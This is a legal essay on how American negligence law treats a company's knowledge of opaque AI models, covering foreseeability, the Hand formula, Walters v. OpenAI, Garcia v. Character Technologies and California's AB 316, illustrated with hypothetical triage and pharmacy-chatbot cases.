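# What companies know about the AI models they run, and how negligence law should treat that knowledge

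## What it means for a company to know its model, and what negligence law asks

Negligence is the part of American tort law (the law of compensation for injuries) that makes people pay for harm they carelessly cause others. A negligence case depends at several points on what the defendant knew, or on what a sensible person in the same position would have found out. Judges developed these rules in cases about barges, cars, shops and schools. The rules now also apply to companies that run machine-learned models, which are programs whose behaviour results from training on large amounts of data. Engineers and lawyers call these programs opaque because nobody can readily explain or predict their outputs by examining their parts. A company can therefore run and test a model for years and still be unsure how much it knows about the model.

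A model's developer is the company that trained it, and its deployer is the company that runs it in a live service. One company can be both, as OpenAI is for its own chatbot, while a hospital that licenses a model from a supplier is only a deployer. The EU's AI Act uses "deployer" more narrowly, for those who use an AI system under their own authority, and calls those who develop one and put it on the market "providers". A production model is a model in use on real customers or cases, together with the software around it.

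### Four kinds of knowledge

A company that says it knows its production model might mean that it knows how the model behaves on average, particular ways the model fails, why the model fails, or how people use it. A company can know any one of these without knowing the others.

A hypothetical hospital licenses a model that reads a nurse's intake note and the patient's vital signs and returns an urgency rank from one to five. Before launch, the hospital runs the model on 20,000 past visits, and the ranks match those of a panel of senior nurses 94 per cent of the time. The hospital now knows fairly well how the model performs on average. But suppose that 200 of those visits came from patients over 75 who were having a heart attack without chest pain and complained of tiredness or nausea instead, and that the model ranked half of them too low. Those 100 mistakes are among 1,200, and nobody has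 sorted them by age and complaint, so the hospital does not know that the model fails in this way. It also does not know that the model fails because its training records came from hospitals whose own staff used to make the same mistake. Nor has it noticed that on busy nights its nurses no longer recheck patients with a low rank, and rely entirely on a model that was meant to give a second opinion.

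Of the things a company could know about a failure, the reason for it is often what the company needs least. A hospital that knows only that older heart patients get low ranks can send everyone over 75 to a nurse. But without knowing the reason, it cannot say which other patients have the same problem.

Older software had gaps of this sort too, but they are wider in learned systems. Nobody wrote a rule about tired 80-year-olds, so there is no line of code for a reviewer to find. No set of test cases can cover everything a nurse might type in an intake note. And when the developer updates the model or the hospital rewords the prompt (the standing instructions sent with each request), the 94 per cent figure is for a system that is no longer running.

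Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, writes that deep learning can yield results that "even their creators do not fully understand or anticipate". But someone who cannot explain a failure may still have anticipated it from a test or earlier complaints, and negligence cases depend mostly on anticipation rather than understanding.

### The steps of a negligence claim

To win a negligence case, a plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach proximately caused an injury, according to the California Supreme Court in *John B. v. Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2006). Lawyers usually divide causation in two, giving five elements: duty, breach, cause in fact, proximate cause and damage. For the details, courts often look to the Restatements of Torts, which set out the common law in numbered sections. They are published by the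 American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Second Restatement dates from the 1960s and 1970s, and the relevant part of the Third from 2010. Each state's courts may decide whether to adopt a section.

The judge decides **duty**, which is whether this defendant owed this sort of person any care. A hospital plainly owes care to the people in its waiting room. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, observes that duty goes unchallenged in most negligence cases, but expects some courts to be reluctant to find a duty where a free AI service injures a distant stranger whom the developer could not have had in mind.

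States disagree about whether courts should consider foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person would have anticipated the harm, when deciding duty. California's judges treat it as a crucial factor, but the drafters of the Third Restatement wanted it removed. *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause* (Zipursky, 2009) explains that they thought a judge who finds "no duty" because the harm was unforeseeable is really deciding breach, which is the jury's job. Steenson (2023) reports that some states still use foreseeability to decide duty, some have rejected the Restatement's approach outright, and some have dropped foreseeability from the duty question. Arizona has both rejected the Restatement's framework and dropped foreseeability. The disagreement matters for opaque models because a company that wins on duty never has to defend its testing to a jury.

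**Breach** is a failure to take reasonable care, and a jury normally decides whether it occurred. The standard is objective. Choi says a court would compare an AI modeller with a reasonably prudent AI modeller, who would be expected to know commonly used techniques but probably not to adopt research that isn't yet established in practice. A modeller who follows industry custom can still be in breach if the whole industry is lax. Choi also suggests a more lenient alternative, the customary standard that courts apply to doctors. Under that standard, a modeller who followed one respectable school of practice would not be in breach even if other schools disagreed.

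Published technical standards are unlikely to settle the matter either way. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, surveyed reported decisions and found that compliance with a standard is almost never conclusive and that non-compliance is rarely enough alone. They expect AI standards, which are appearing before there is much experience with accidents, to be used in court mainly as evidence. A standard can be evidence of what people in the field knew at the time. If a published protocol recommends checking a triage model's errors by age, a hospital that skipped the check would need to explain why, but it would not automatically lose.

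**Cause in fact** means that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. The plaintiff must therefore link the injury to the specific careless act or omission. Choi thinks cause in fact will often be easy to prove with AI, since when a self-driving car hits a highway barrier, there is little doubt that the driving caused the crash. But if the hospital's carelessness was failing to run a test, the family must persuade a jury that the test would have exposed the problem and that the hospital would have acted on it in time. Choi recognises that a defendant can argue that no extra safety measure would have prevented the injury.

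**Proximate cause** limits which consequences the defendant is liable for. Under section 29 of the Third Restatement, liability extends only to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless. In the stock example, which Zipursky repeats, a father hands his child a loaded gun and the child drops it on someone's foot. The claim fails because handing over the gun was careless due to the risk that it might go off, and an unloaded gun would have hurt the foot just as much. Similarly, proving that the model ranks heart patients badly would not help a visitor who trips over the cable of the hospital's intake tablet.

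**Damage** means an actual injury, usually to body or property. A hospital that ran the model carelessly for a year but hurt nobody is not liable for negligence. Courts also often reject claims from plaintiffs who have lost only money.

### The Hand formula

The standard way to reason about breach comes from a shipping accident. On 4 January 1944 a string of barges broke loose in New York Harbor, and a tanker's propeller holed one of them, the *Anna C*, which sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. Had he been on board he could have called for help from two nearby tugs, whose pumps would have kept the barge afloat. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand, sitting on the federal appeals court in New York, had to decide whether leaving the barge unattended was careless. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty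 depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it did (L, for loss) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Omitting a precaution is careless when

B < P × L

The probability varied with place and time. Hand held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, given the crowded wartime harbour, the constant shifting of barges and the short January days. The court left open whether the same applied at night.

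Section 3 of the Third Restatement states the same idea without the algebra. H2O's open casebook chapter *Breach of Duty* reprints the section's wording, which lists the main factors as the "foreseeable likelihood" of harm, its "foreseeable severity" and the burden of precautions. Zipursky points out that the word "foreseeable" matters because it makes P the probability a reasonable person would have estimated beforehand, not the one that emerges with hindsight.

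Some figures for the triage model make this concrete. Say that a nurse's re-check of every low-ranked patient over 75 would cost $60,000 a year and would prevent all the deaths in question, and that a death counts as a loss of $5 million. Before launch, a reasonable hospital that had read about similar systems would have seen a one-in-ten chance that the model had a serious blind spot for older patients. A blind spot of that sort would carry a 10 per cent chance of a death each year. P is then 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, and P × L is $50,000. That is less than $60,000, so omitting the re-check is not careless. Now a patient dies, and investigators establish that the blind spot was there from the start. The yearly chance of a death was really 10 per cent, and P × L was really $500,000. On the question of the re-check, that figure does not count against the hospital. (It would not help the hospital,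 either, if its managers had sincerely put the chance at zero, since the estimate that matters is a reasonable hospital's and not their own.)

Even if a hospital is right not to re-check everyone, it can still be negligent for not testing the model. Under comment j to section 3, as Zipursky reports it, reasonable care sometimes includes taking steps to learn how likely an injury is. Suppose a test that sorted the model's errors by age and complaint would cost $10,000 and would reliably reveal the blind spot. With no test and no re-check, the expected loss in the first year is $50,000. With the test, the hospital pays for the re-check only in the one case in ten where it turns out to be needed, at an expected cost of $6,000. The $10,000 test therefore saves an expected $44,000.

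For opaque systems this second calculation is probably the more important one, because the jury then has to judge the company's failure to find out. The result depends heavily on the estimated probability. If a reasonable hospital would have put the chance of a blind spot at one in a hundred, the expected saving from the test would have been $4,400, less than its price. Juries rarely have numbers like these, so in a real case the parties would argue over how much suspicion was reasonable before anyone had looked. However, the court in *John B.*, a case about HIV transmission, held that a small risk does not excuse a defendant where the harm is grave and the precaution is not onerous.

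### Degrees of knowledge

A negligence plaintiff need not prove that the defendant foresaw anything. Other claims demand more, and lawyers have names for the degrees.

Actual knowledge is what the defendant in fact knew. The hospital has it once its safety officer reads a report on the older heart patients, assuming the officer's knowledge counts as the hospital's.

Under section 12(1) of the Second Restatement, a person has "reason to know" a fact if they have information that would lead someone of reasonable intelligence to infer it or to act as though it were true. A defendant of superior intelligence is compared with someone of the same intelligence, which presumably sets a higher standard for a developer that employs machine-learning specialists.

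Constructive knowledge is the wider category, covering whatever the law attributes to a defendant because someone using reasonable care would have known it. In *John B.* a husband accused of infecting his wife argued that only a positive test or a diagnosis could count as knowledge. The majority held that liability extends at least to people with reason to know of their infection, partly because requiring actual knowledge would discourage testing. Two justices would have required actual knowledge. The majority also cautioned that "constructive knowledge" covers a range of mental states, from deliberate indifference to a high risk down to merely not knowing what one should have known.

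An opaque model causes most trouble at the bottom of that range. "Should have known" covers what further investigation would have revealed, while "reason to know" does not. Defence lawyers for school districts drew this distinction in CLM's *Unfair Standard?* (2014). They wanted juries to hear the narrower phrase, "reason to know", but they had authority for their reading of it. In the California Supreme Court's *John Doe v. City of Los Angeles* (2007), two men sued over sexual abuse by a police officer in the 1970s, under a statute that allowed late claims if the defendants knew or had reason to know of the officer's earlier crimes, or were otherwise on notice of them. The men argued that the defendants had seen enough to make them investigate. The court replied that "reason to know" concerns inferences from facts the defendant already has, and it upheld the dismissal of the suits.

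The hospital's 20,000 test results are hard to classify under this scheme. The hospital has all 100 errors in its records, but someone would have to sort the results to see the pattern. Neither California case settles whether unsorted data is information from which a reasonable person would infer the fault, or only the starting point for an inquiry that nobody made.

Wilful blindness is deliberate ignorance. In *Global-Tech Appliances*, a 2011 patent case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind if they believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. A manager who suspects that a model has a blind spot and cancels a test to avoid confirming it would qualify. A manager who never thought of testing would not, however careless the omission, because the Court meant the doctrine to require more than recklessness or negligence.

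Punitive damages, which punish rather than compensate, depend on what the defendant did with its knowledge. Under the California jury instruction in Justia's *CACI No. 3945. Punitive Damages*, a person acts with "knowing disregard" when they are aware of the probable dangerous consequences of their conduct and deliberately fail to avoid them. According to the case law quoted in Justia's *CACI No. 3946. Punitive Damages*, the defendant need not have wished to injure anyone, though the conduct must also be despicable. If the defendant is a company, an officer, director or managing agent must have taken part in the conduct, authorised it or knowingly approved it afterwards. Justia's *CACI No. 3940. Punitive Damages* requires clear and convincing proof, a higher standard than the ordinary civil one. Federal juries in the western states may hear a somewhat looser test, because the Ninth Circuit's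 *5.5 Punitive Damages* allows punitive damages for "reckless disregard" of the plaintiff's rights.

Intent goes beyond all of these. Under section 8A of the Second Restatement, a person intends the consequences of an act if they desire them or believe they are substantially certain to follow. Steenson and Wahlund (2011) reproduce the section in a table of Minnesota cases in *Appendix*.

A company can also be liable for what it says about its model. *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District*, a 1997 California case, sets out two Restatement rules on false statements that lead to physical harm. Carelessness is enough under section 311. Section 310 requires knowledge, but a speaker can meet that requirement by knowing that he "has not the knowledge which he professes". A deployer that assures the public it understands how its model reaches decisions, while knowing that it does not, comes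 close to fitting that description.

| Claim | What the plaintiff must prove about knowledge | In the triage example |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, including negligent failure to warn | Constructive knowledge is enough | A reasonable hospital would have tested by age |
| Negligent misstatement (§ 311) | Carelessness about the truth | A brochure calls the model accurate at all ages, and nobody checked |
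| Knowing misstatement (§ 310) | Knowledge that the statement is false, or that the speaker lacks the knowledge professed | The brochure's author knows that nobody understands the rankings |
| Late claims under the statute in *Doe* | Actual knowledge, reason to know, or other notice | None |
| Induced patent infringement | Actual knowledge or wilful blindness | None |
| Punitive damages in California | Awareness of probable danger and deliberate failure to avoid it, at managerial level | The chief medical officer reads the report and leaves the model running |
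| Intentional torts (§ 8A) | Desire for the harm, or belief that it is substantially certain | Hard to imagine here |

A single trial can involve several of these rows, as shown by the verdict form in *K.G.M.*, a California case against social media companies.

### Is ignorance a defence or the fault itself?

On one view, a company that does not understand its model is blameless when the model does something nobody expected. A decision in CALI's *Duty As a Function of Foreseeability* states the general rule that a defendant is not liable in negligence for an injury that could not reasonably be foreseen. Abungu rejects this defence for AI agents but expects companies to argue that they took reasonable care and that the particular chain of events was too novel for anyone to predict. Their argument has some merit. A hospital that uses a model for triage could always take the precaution of not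 running it, but the burden of that precaution includes delayed care for every patient whom the model would have got to a doctor sooner. If fewer people die when the hospital uses the model than when it doesn't, a jury that found the hospital at fault simply for using it would be blaming it for making the safer choice.

On the other view, a company is at fault for running a system it does not understand. Choi argues that a developer would likely still be responsible for "sending out a volatile system without proper controls" even if the model's behaviour were so unpredictable that the developer could not foresee the specific harm. Abungu adds that opacity results from developers' design choices.

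The two sides are partly discussing different decisions. The defence focuses on one ranking on one night and asks whether anybody could have predicted it. Choi's argument concerns the launch, when the hospital knew it had never checked how the model treats older patients. Negligence law clearly allows a plaintiff to challenge the decision to launch, so "we could not have known what it would do" is a weaker defence than it sounds. The plaintiff must still name a precaution, such as a test, a nurse's second look or a delay, that was worth the burden given what a reasonable hospital would have believed at the time.

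A jury's verdict is hard to predict because it depends so much on how the harm is described. Owen (2009) calls foreseeability the moral thread of negligence law but concedes that it gives little guidance, quoting the complaint that "in one sense everything is foreseeable, in another sense nothing". Before it signed the licence, a hospital could have foreseen that a patient might die after a triage error. But if the same death is described as the result of a model that was right 94 per cent of the time misreading nausea in an 80-year-old man, it may not have been foreseeable to anyone.

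## Whether a company must foresee the particular failure or only the kind of harm

Lawyers call it a level-of-generality problem when foreseeability depends on how someone describes the harm. Abungu expects people injured by AI systems to describe the risk in general terms, and the companies they sue to stress the particular chain of events. Both descriptions can be accurate, and the rule that a harm must be foreseeable does not by itself determine which one a court should use.

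### One injury described three ways

A hypothetical pharmacy chain runs a chatbot that answers customers' questions about medicines, using a model licensed from a developer. A man asks it about flea treatment and mentions that his dog weighs 30 kilograms. Forty messages later, he asks how much of the liquid painkiller acetaminophen to give his feverish daughter. She weighs 10 kilograms, but he doesn't mention it and the chatbot doesn't ask. It calculates the dose from the dog's weight. For three days he gives her four doses a day, each three times the proper amount, and she suffers liver damage.

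| Description of the harm | Could a reasonable pharmacy chain have foreseen it? | Precaution the description suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives wrong information about a medicine and someone gets hurt | Yes, easily | Don't run the chatbot, or warn customers that it makes mistakes |
| A chatbot tells a parent to give a child too much of a common medicine | Probably, if dosing errors had turned up in tests, complaints or the trade press | Make the chatbot ask for the child's weight, or pass dosing questions to a pharmacist |
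| A chatbot takes a dog's weight from forty messages earlier and applies it to a toddler | Almost certainly not | None, unless somebody had thought of it |

If the judge adopts the top description, the family wins the point whatever the evidence, and under the bottom one the chain does. Only the middle description makes the answer depend on evidence about what the chain knew or could have found out. It would also have been the most useful to the chain beforehand, because passing dosing questions to a pharmacist would have protected the girl even though nobody had imagined the dog.

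### Two British burns cases

Two British decisions from the early 1960s show the problem in its simplest form. They don't bind American courts, but lawyers now make the same arguments about AI.

In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole covered by a tent and surrounded by paraffin lamps while they took a tea break. Two boys, aged eight and ten, took one of the lamps inside to explore. It fell down the hole, the paraffin vaporised and exploded, and the younger boy fell in and was severely burned. Nobody would have expected the lamp to explode, but the House of Lords found for the boy because anyone could have foreseen that a child playing with a paraffin lamp might get burned. Lord Reid reasoned that a known source of danger had caused the accident, and that the unforeseeable way it happened was no defence.

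In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a factory kept molten cyanide at about 800°C in a cauldron with an asbestos-cement cover. A worker knocked a cover into the liquid. The splash hurt nobody, but a minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned a man standing nearby. Later experiments showed that intense heat caused a chemical change in the cover that produced steam. Nobody at the factory had known this could happen or had reason to know it. The Court of Appeal found for the employer. It accepted that a splash was foreseeable, but refused to treat the eruption as a kind of splash.

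Both victims suffered burns, and in both cases everyone knew the substance was dangerous. If the relevant harm is "burns", Doughty should have won, but if it is "burns from an explosion", Hughes should have lost.

One way to reconcile the cases is to ask why the conduct was careless, which is how section 29 of the Third Restatement limits liability. Leaving lamps near an unguarded hole was careless because a child might get burned, and a child did. Knocking the cover into the molten cyanide was careless because it might splash someone, but the splash did no harm. This test helps, but the judge still has to choose how to describe the risk. A judge could just as well say that knocking things into molten cyanide is careless because it may throw the liquid at people, and then Doughty wins.

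The girl's family would rely on *Hughes*. The danger in letting a chatbot answer dosing questions is a wrong dose, and she received one, even if it came about in an odd way. The chain would rely on *Doughty* and argue that it had guarded against false statements about medicines, whereas here a true formula was applied to the wrong animal. The family has the stronger argument, because precautions about dosing are meant to prevent overdoses. *Doughty* would fit better if the chatbot had forwarded the man's questions to his employer and he had lost his job, since rules about doses aren't meant to prevent that kind of harm.

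### Where American courts ask for more detail

American judges have argued over the same point at least since *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928). A railway guard dislodged a passenger's package, which turned out to hold fireworks, and the explosion injured Helen Palsgraf, a bystander some distance away. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held for the majority that the railway owed her no duty because she was outside the zone of foreseeable danger. Judge William Andrews dissented. He thought everyone owes a duty of care to the world at large, and that a jury should decide, as a question of proximate cause, whether an injury is too remote.

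Courts still disagree. Abungu summarises a 2011 study by the torts scholar W. Jonathan Cardi, who reviewed decisions on duty from every American jurisdiction. Most courts that consider foreseeability when deciding duty examine the particular plaintiff's injury or risk. Others ask whether the injury fits a class of risk that the defendant created, although the answer often depends on the facts of the case too. Only a handful consistently ask whether the defendant created a general range of harm, and leave the specific injury to proximate cause.

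Courts are less strict about breach, and most do not require the exact injury to have been foreseeable. Cardi gives the example of two friends who drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox, and the other hits a parked car and kills two teenagers. The friends were equally careless, even though the damages differ enormously.

A company that wants to argue from a detail like the dog's weight therefore has its best chance when a judge is deciding duty in a state whose courts look closely at the facts. If the argument fails there, the jury deciding breach will probably consider a more general question.

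### The case for the narrow reading

Defendants' best argument is that they had no notice of the particular failure. Every company that runs a model knows that it will sometimes be wrong, just as every hospital knows that some of its nurses will make mistakes, but the company doesn't know which answer, customer or subject will be involved. A pharmacy chain that knows only that one answer in a thousand is wrong, for example, cannot tell which one to stop. Negligence requires foreseeability because people can take precautions only against risks they could know about. Abungu quotes Oliver Wendell Holmes's nineteenth-century version of this requirement, which excuses an actor who "neither did nor could, with due care, have foreseen any harm resulting".

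Hindsight makes this worse. After the girl falls ill, her family's lawyers can search millions of stored conversations and will probably find one in which the chatbot confused two numbers. Before the injury, that conversation was one oddity among thousands, most of them harmless. A jury shown that one conversation will find it hard to believe that nobody noticed it.

A very general standard would also give a company no legal reason to do more testing. "Wrong information about a medicine may hurt someone" was true on the day the chain launched its chatbot. It would still be true after ten years of excellent testing, and it is equally true of the chain's most careless competitor. If that were enough for liability, a company would be at fault no matter how much care it took.

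Choi thinks a developer has a stronger claim that harm was unforeseeable when somebody else has retrained its model and the result behaves quite differently. He thinks the claim is weaker when the developer blames malicious users, because courts have sometimes treated hijacking as a foreseeable form of attack.

### *Walters v. OpenAI*

In May 2025, a Georgia court considered the narrow reading's central claim. Two years earlier, Frederick Riehl, who edits a gun-rights website, had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation. According to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*, ChatGPT accurately summarised the excerpts that Riehl pasted in. When he gave it a link to the complaint instead, it invented a summary that named the radio host Mark Walters, who had nothing to do with the case. The ABA Journal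 reports that the summary described Walters as "defrauding and embezzling funds" from the foundation. Riehl knew within 90 minutes that this was false and did not publish it, but Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the evidence could not support the claim. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, identifies three independent grounds for the ruling: nobody in Riehl's position could reasonably have read the output as stating facts, Walters had not shown fault, and his case on damages failed. Because Walters had conceded that he suffered no actual damage, Goldman concludes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that the case was too weak to offer more than limited insights.

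On fault, Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would hallucinate (produce fluent falsehoods). In a passage that Goldman quotes, Cason answered that Walters had found no case holding a publisher negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake". Holding a company negligent on that basis would be strict liability, meaning liability without fault. A company that ran a language model would have to pay for the model's errors however careful it had been.

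Cason compared OpenAI with a reasonable publisher. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), Walters offered no evidence of what such a publisher would have done and did not rebut testimony from OpenAI's expert that the company led the industry in reducing false output.

Public figures must also prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) argued that Walters is a nationally known public figure, and Cason agreed. The think tank AEI reports that she held that Walters had not shown that anybody at the company could have known this particular answer was likely to be wrong. This requirement to show knowledge of a particular error comes from the law of actual malice. Defendants will be tempted to apply it more widely, but a pharmacy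 chain sued for negligence over a child's liver could not rely on it.

On negligence, Cason seems to have assumed that OpenAI foresaw hallucinations. She relied partly on its "robust and recurrent warnings" about them (quoted in Bar and Bench), and a company cannot warn of something it has not foreseen. OpenAI won because the evidence pointed to reasonable care. *Walters* is therefore much better authority on breach than on foreseeability, and even on breach it is one trial judge's alternative ground in a defamation case.

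### The case for the broad reading

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that the defendants' argument fails under existing law, because negligence requires only that the category of harm be foreseeable, not the precise harm. Herbosch blames much of the worry about unpredictable AI on "technological exceptionalism", the assumption that a new technology must need new law. A company may not know which scans its diagnostic tool will misread, but it knows that the tool will misread some and roughly what happens to patients when it does.

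Gabriel Weil, whose 2024 article on tort law and catastrophic AI risk Abungu summarises, takes a similar view of proximate cause. Weil accepts that some failures, such as a complex mismatch between a system's goals and its makers' intentions, create deep uncertainty about what is foreseeable. He still recommends that judges take a broad view and hold developers liable when the general risk was reasonably foreseeable, even if the specific harm was not. Other scholars whom Abungu cites think it is unclear how courts will decide.

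There is a good answer to the complaint about guidance under the broad reading. Even if the company could foresee the kind of harm, the plaintiff must still show that it took an unreasonable risk. Herbosch compares this with medicine, where the law does not expect a competent doctor to save every patient. He would have courts ask whether the deployer could reasonably rely on this system for this job, considering whether the system suited the task and how closely the deployer supervised it. If nobody can usefully check individual outputs, courts would focus on the decision to use the system and to keep using it.

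The standard of care for a deployer comes from its existing relationship with the person harmed, and a pharmacy chain cannot lower that standard by using software. A competent pharmacist asks how much a toddler weighs before naming a dose, so the chain has little basis for claiming that the law gave it no guidance.

Put this way, the broad reading is compatible with *Walters*. Cason rejected the argument that knowing about errors makes a company negligent, and Herbosch doesn't make that argument. The two sides still differ over duty and proximate cause. On either issue, a narrow enough description of the harm can end a case even though the company was careless.

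Herbosch's argument concerns systems that perform specific tasks, whose harms are easy to list. He concedes that more capable AI might behave in ways that make even the category of harm unpredictable, and he expects the line between the two to blur as agents take on more kinds of task. He still maintains that today's agents resemble traditional products more than people commonly assume (Herbosch 2025, *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*).

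The harms a general-purpose chatbot can cause are hard to put in one useful category. One product may be used to draft a contract, discuss a rash and keep a lonely teenager company, and the only category that covers all of these is something like "harm from bad output". That is the top row of the table, where foreseeability excludes almost nothing. The problem is more serious for the developer than for most deployers, because a deployer such as the pharmacy chain narrows the category when it chooses to use a general model to answer questions about medicines.

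### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Two days after *Walters*, a federal court in Florida let a negligence claim over a chatbot go forward. Character Technologies ran an app where users talked to chatbots playing fictional characters, celebrities or professionals. Megan Garcia alleged that her son Sewell Setzer III began using it at 14, became dependent on it, withdrew from his family and friends, and killed himself in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of the characters. She sued the company, its two founders and Google.

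In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the defendants argued that they owed Sewell no duty. Florida law does not ordinarily require anyone to prevent another person's suicide unless they have taken custody or control of that person. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida found no authority for Garcia's theory that the company's control over its app could substitute for custody or control of Sewell. But it did find a duty under *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992), in which the Florida Supreme Court held that a duty arises whenever someone's activity creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" and they are in a position to control the risk. The district court held that, on Garcia's allegations, releasing the app to the public had created such a risk.

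This applies the broad reading to duty. Garcia did not have to allege that anyone had foreseen a conversation like Sewell's last one. Some of the warnings she alleged were still fairly specific. According to the complaint, Google had earlier refused to release a chatbot that the founders built there, citing its safety and fairness policies, and Google employees had worried that users might "ascribe too much meaning to the text". The employees' alleged concern falls well short of predicting a suicide, but it is more specific than knowing that chatbots make mistakes, because it describes a way people might come to harm even if the chatbot worked as intended.

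The ruling decided only whether the suit could proceed. At that stage a court must take the plaintiff's allegations as true, whereas Cason ruled on the evidence after Walters had a chance to collect it. Under *McCain*, proximate cause is also a separate question from duty, and it depends on whether the defendant foreseeably and substantially caused the specific injury that occurred. A Florida company that loses on duty can therefore raise the details again later, when arguing proximate cause. In the same ruling, the court allowed Garcia's failure-to-warn claim to proceed but noted that such a claim fails if the plaintiff already knew of the risk.

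### What a reasonable modeller knows

If the outcome depends on how someone describes the harm, it would help if the lawyers did not choose the description. Choi's proposal could offer a way to do this, although its main purpose is to settle how careful AI developers must be. He would focus on the people who build and maintain AI systems, and perhaps judge them by the customs of their profession, as courts judge doctors.

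Under either the ordinary standard or the professional one, a court needs to know what competent people in the field know. Choi would vary the expected knowledge by job. A court might expect an AI modeller to know what someone with a doctorate in machine learning knows, and an analyst who cleans training data to know what a college graduate knows. The application matters too, so someone building a medical chatbot would have to know things that someone building a video game would not.

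In the pharmacy case, an expert witness would need to say whether people who build medical chatbots test for dosing errors, and whether they do so in long conversations as well as short ones. If they do, the middle description in the table is the natural one, because the profession itself describes the failure that way. If their standard tests also check whether a chatbot confuses one person's details with another's, even the error involving the dog becomes foreseeable. If nobody in the field had ever seen such a failure, the company's position begins to resemble the employer's in *Doughty*.

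This requires a profession with settled views. Choi is cautiously hopeful, since commercial developers use similar techniques and the community is fairly small. But he points out that, according to the risk framework published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, there is no consensus on how to measure AI risks reliably. The customary standard can work despite such disagreement, since it would still rule out obviously unacceptable practices and require experts to state in court what the custom is.

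The customary standard also has a weakness. If a field does little testing, its modellers would be expected to know little. Goldman raises a version of this worry about *Walters*, where OpenAI's industry-leading efforts counted in its favour. A company of that size more or less sets the industry standard, so it will probably always meet it, while smaller companies may not. The customary standard would give a clearer answer, but courts would lose much of their power to find a whole industry careless.

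### What California's AB 316 removes

A California statute, AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The pharmacy chain could not tell a California jury that it is not responsible because the chatbot chose the dog's weight by itself.

This defence was never strong. A defendant can sometimes escape liability because an independent actor intervened between the careless act and the injury, but Choi is not persuaded that the defendant's own model counts as such an actor. The statute expressly leaves other defences open, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people, so it does not make companies liable for everything their models do.

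The same testimony can support both arguments. An engineer might testify that nobody programmed the chatbot to use the dog's weight. AB 316 forbids the chain to argue from this that the chatbot is to blame, but permits it to argue that no reasonable company would have expected the error. Judges will have to explain the difference to juries, who may find it hard to keep in mind. The statute also doesn't settle whether the company must foresee the particular failure or only the kind of harm.

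### Public warnings as evidence

AI executives often warn the public about their own technology. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that placed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People injured by AI will want to show juries statements like this. American courts generally allow a company's own statements as evidence against it, although a judge can exclude a statement if the risk of unfairly prejudicing the jury substantially outweighs its value as evidence.

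A warning that AI could cause human extinction proves very little in a negligence case over a toddler's medication dose. It might help establish duty in a state like Florida, where a general risk is enough, but a pharmacy chain's duty to its customers is hardly in doubt. To decide breach, the jury needs some idea of how likely a dosing error was and what it would have cost to prevent, and the warning provides neither. A remark about AI in general also doesn't show the awareness of probable danger that California requires for punitive damages. If courts treated such remarks as admissions, executives would have a reason to stop making them.

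Warnings can even help the defendant. In *Walters*, OpenAI's warnings to users counted as evidence of reasonable care and were part of the reason that nobody in Riehl's position would have believed the output. But those warnings worked because Riehl had seen them. A warning given in a conference speech would do nothing for a father who looks up a dose without having heard it.

A more specific statement is stronger evidence. Suppose the developer's chief executive had told an interviewer that its chatbots lose track of who is who in long conversations, and that this worries the company most when people ask about medicines. That statement would count heavily against the developer because it describes the kind of failure and the kind of victim, and points to a precaution. It would also bear on what the pharmacy chain should have known, since a reasonable company reads what its supplier says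 publicly about the product.

Even then, the interview may matter less than the evidence behind it. An executive who says that answers get worse in long conversations has presumably seen test results. In discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant documents, the girl's family can ask for those results, their date and the names of the people who received them.

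## The case that opacity should count against the company that chose it

If the girl's family ask for test results, they may get none because nobody ran the tests, or they may get thousands of pages that show what the chatbot said but not why. Either way, the company can argue that the errors were unforeseeable because nobody can explain how the system works. Abungu answers that the developer chose to build such a system, so the resulting doubt should count against the developer and not the person who was hurt.

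### Opacity as a design choice

Developers build today's language models on transformers, neural networks whose billions of parameters (numbers that training adjusts) interact in ways nobody can easily follow. Abungu points out that developers could instead use decision trees, written rules or small neural networks, which are easier to inspect. They prefer transformers because these tend to be more accurate or can do things that simpler models can't. On this view, opacity results from choosing performance, and autonomy is a similar choice. In reinforcement learning, for example, engineers specify a reward and let the model work out how to earn it, so they give up the ability to predict what it will do in every situation.

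Abungu then argues that it would be unfair for a company to escape liability by pointing to unpredictability it created. Opaque and autonomous designs make unexpected harm more likely, and the company chose one for accuracy, efficiency and commercial success. Abungu therefore wants courts to relax the foreseeability requirement in favour of injured people.

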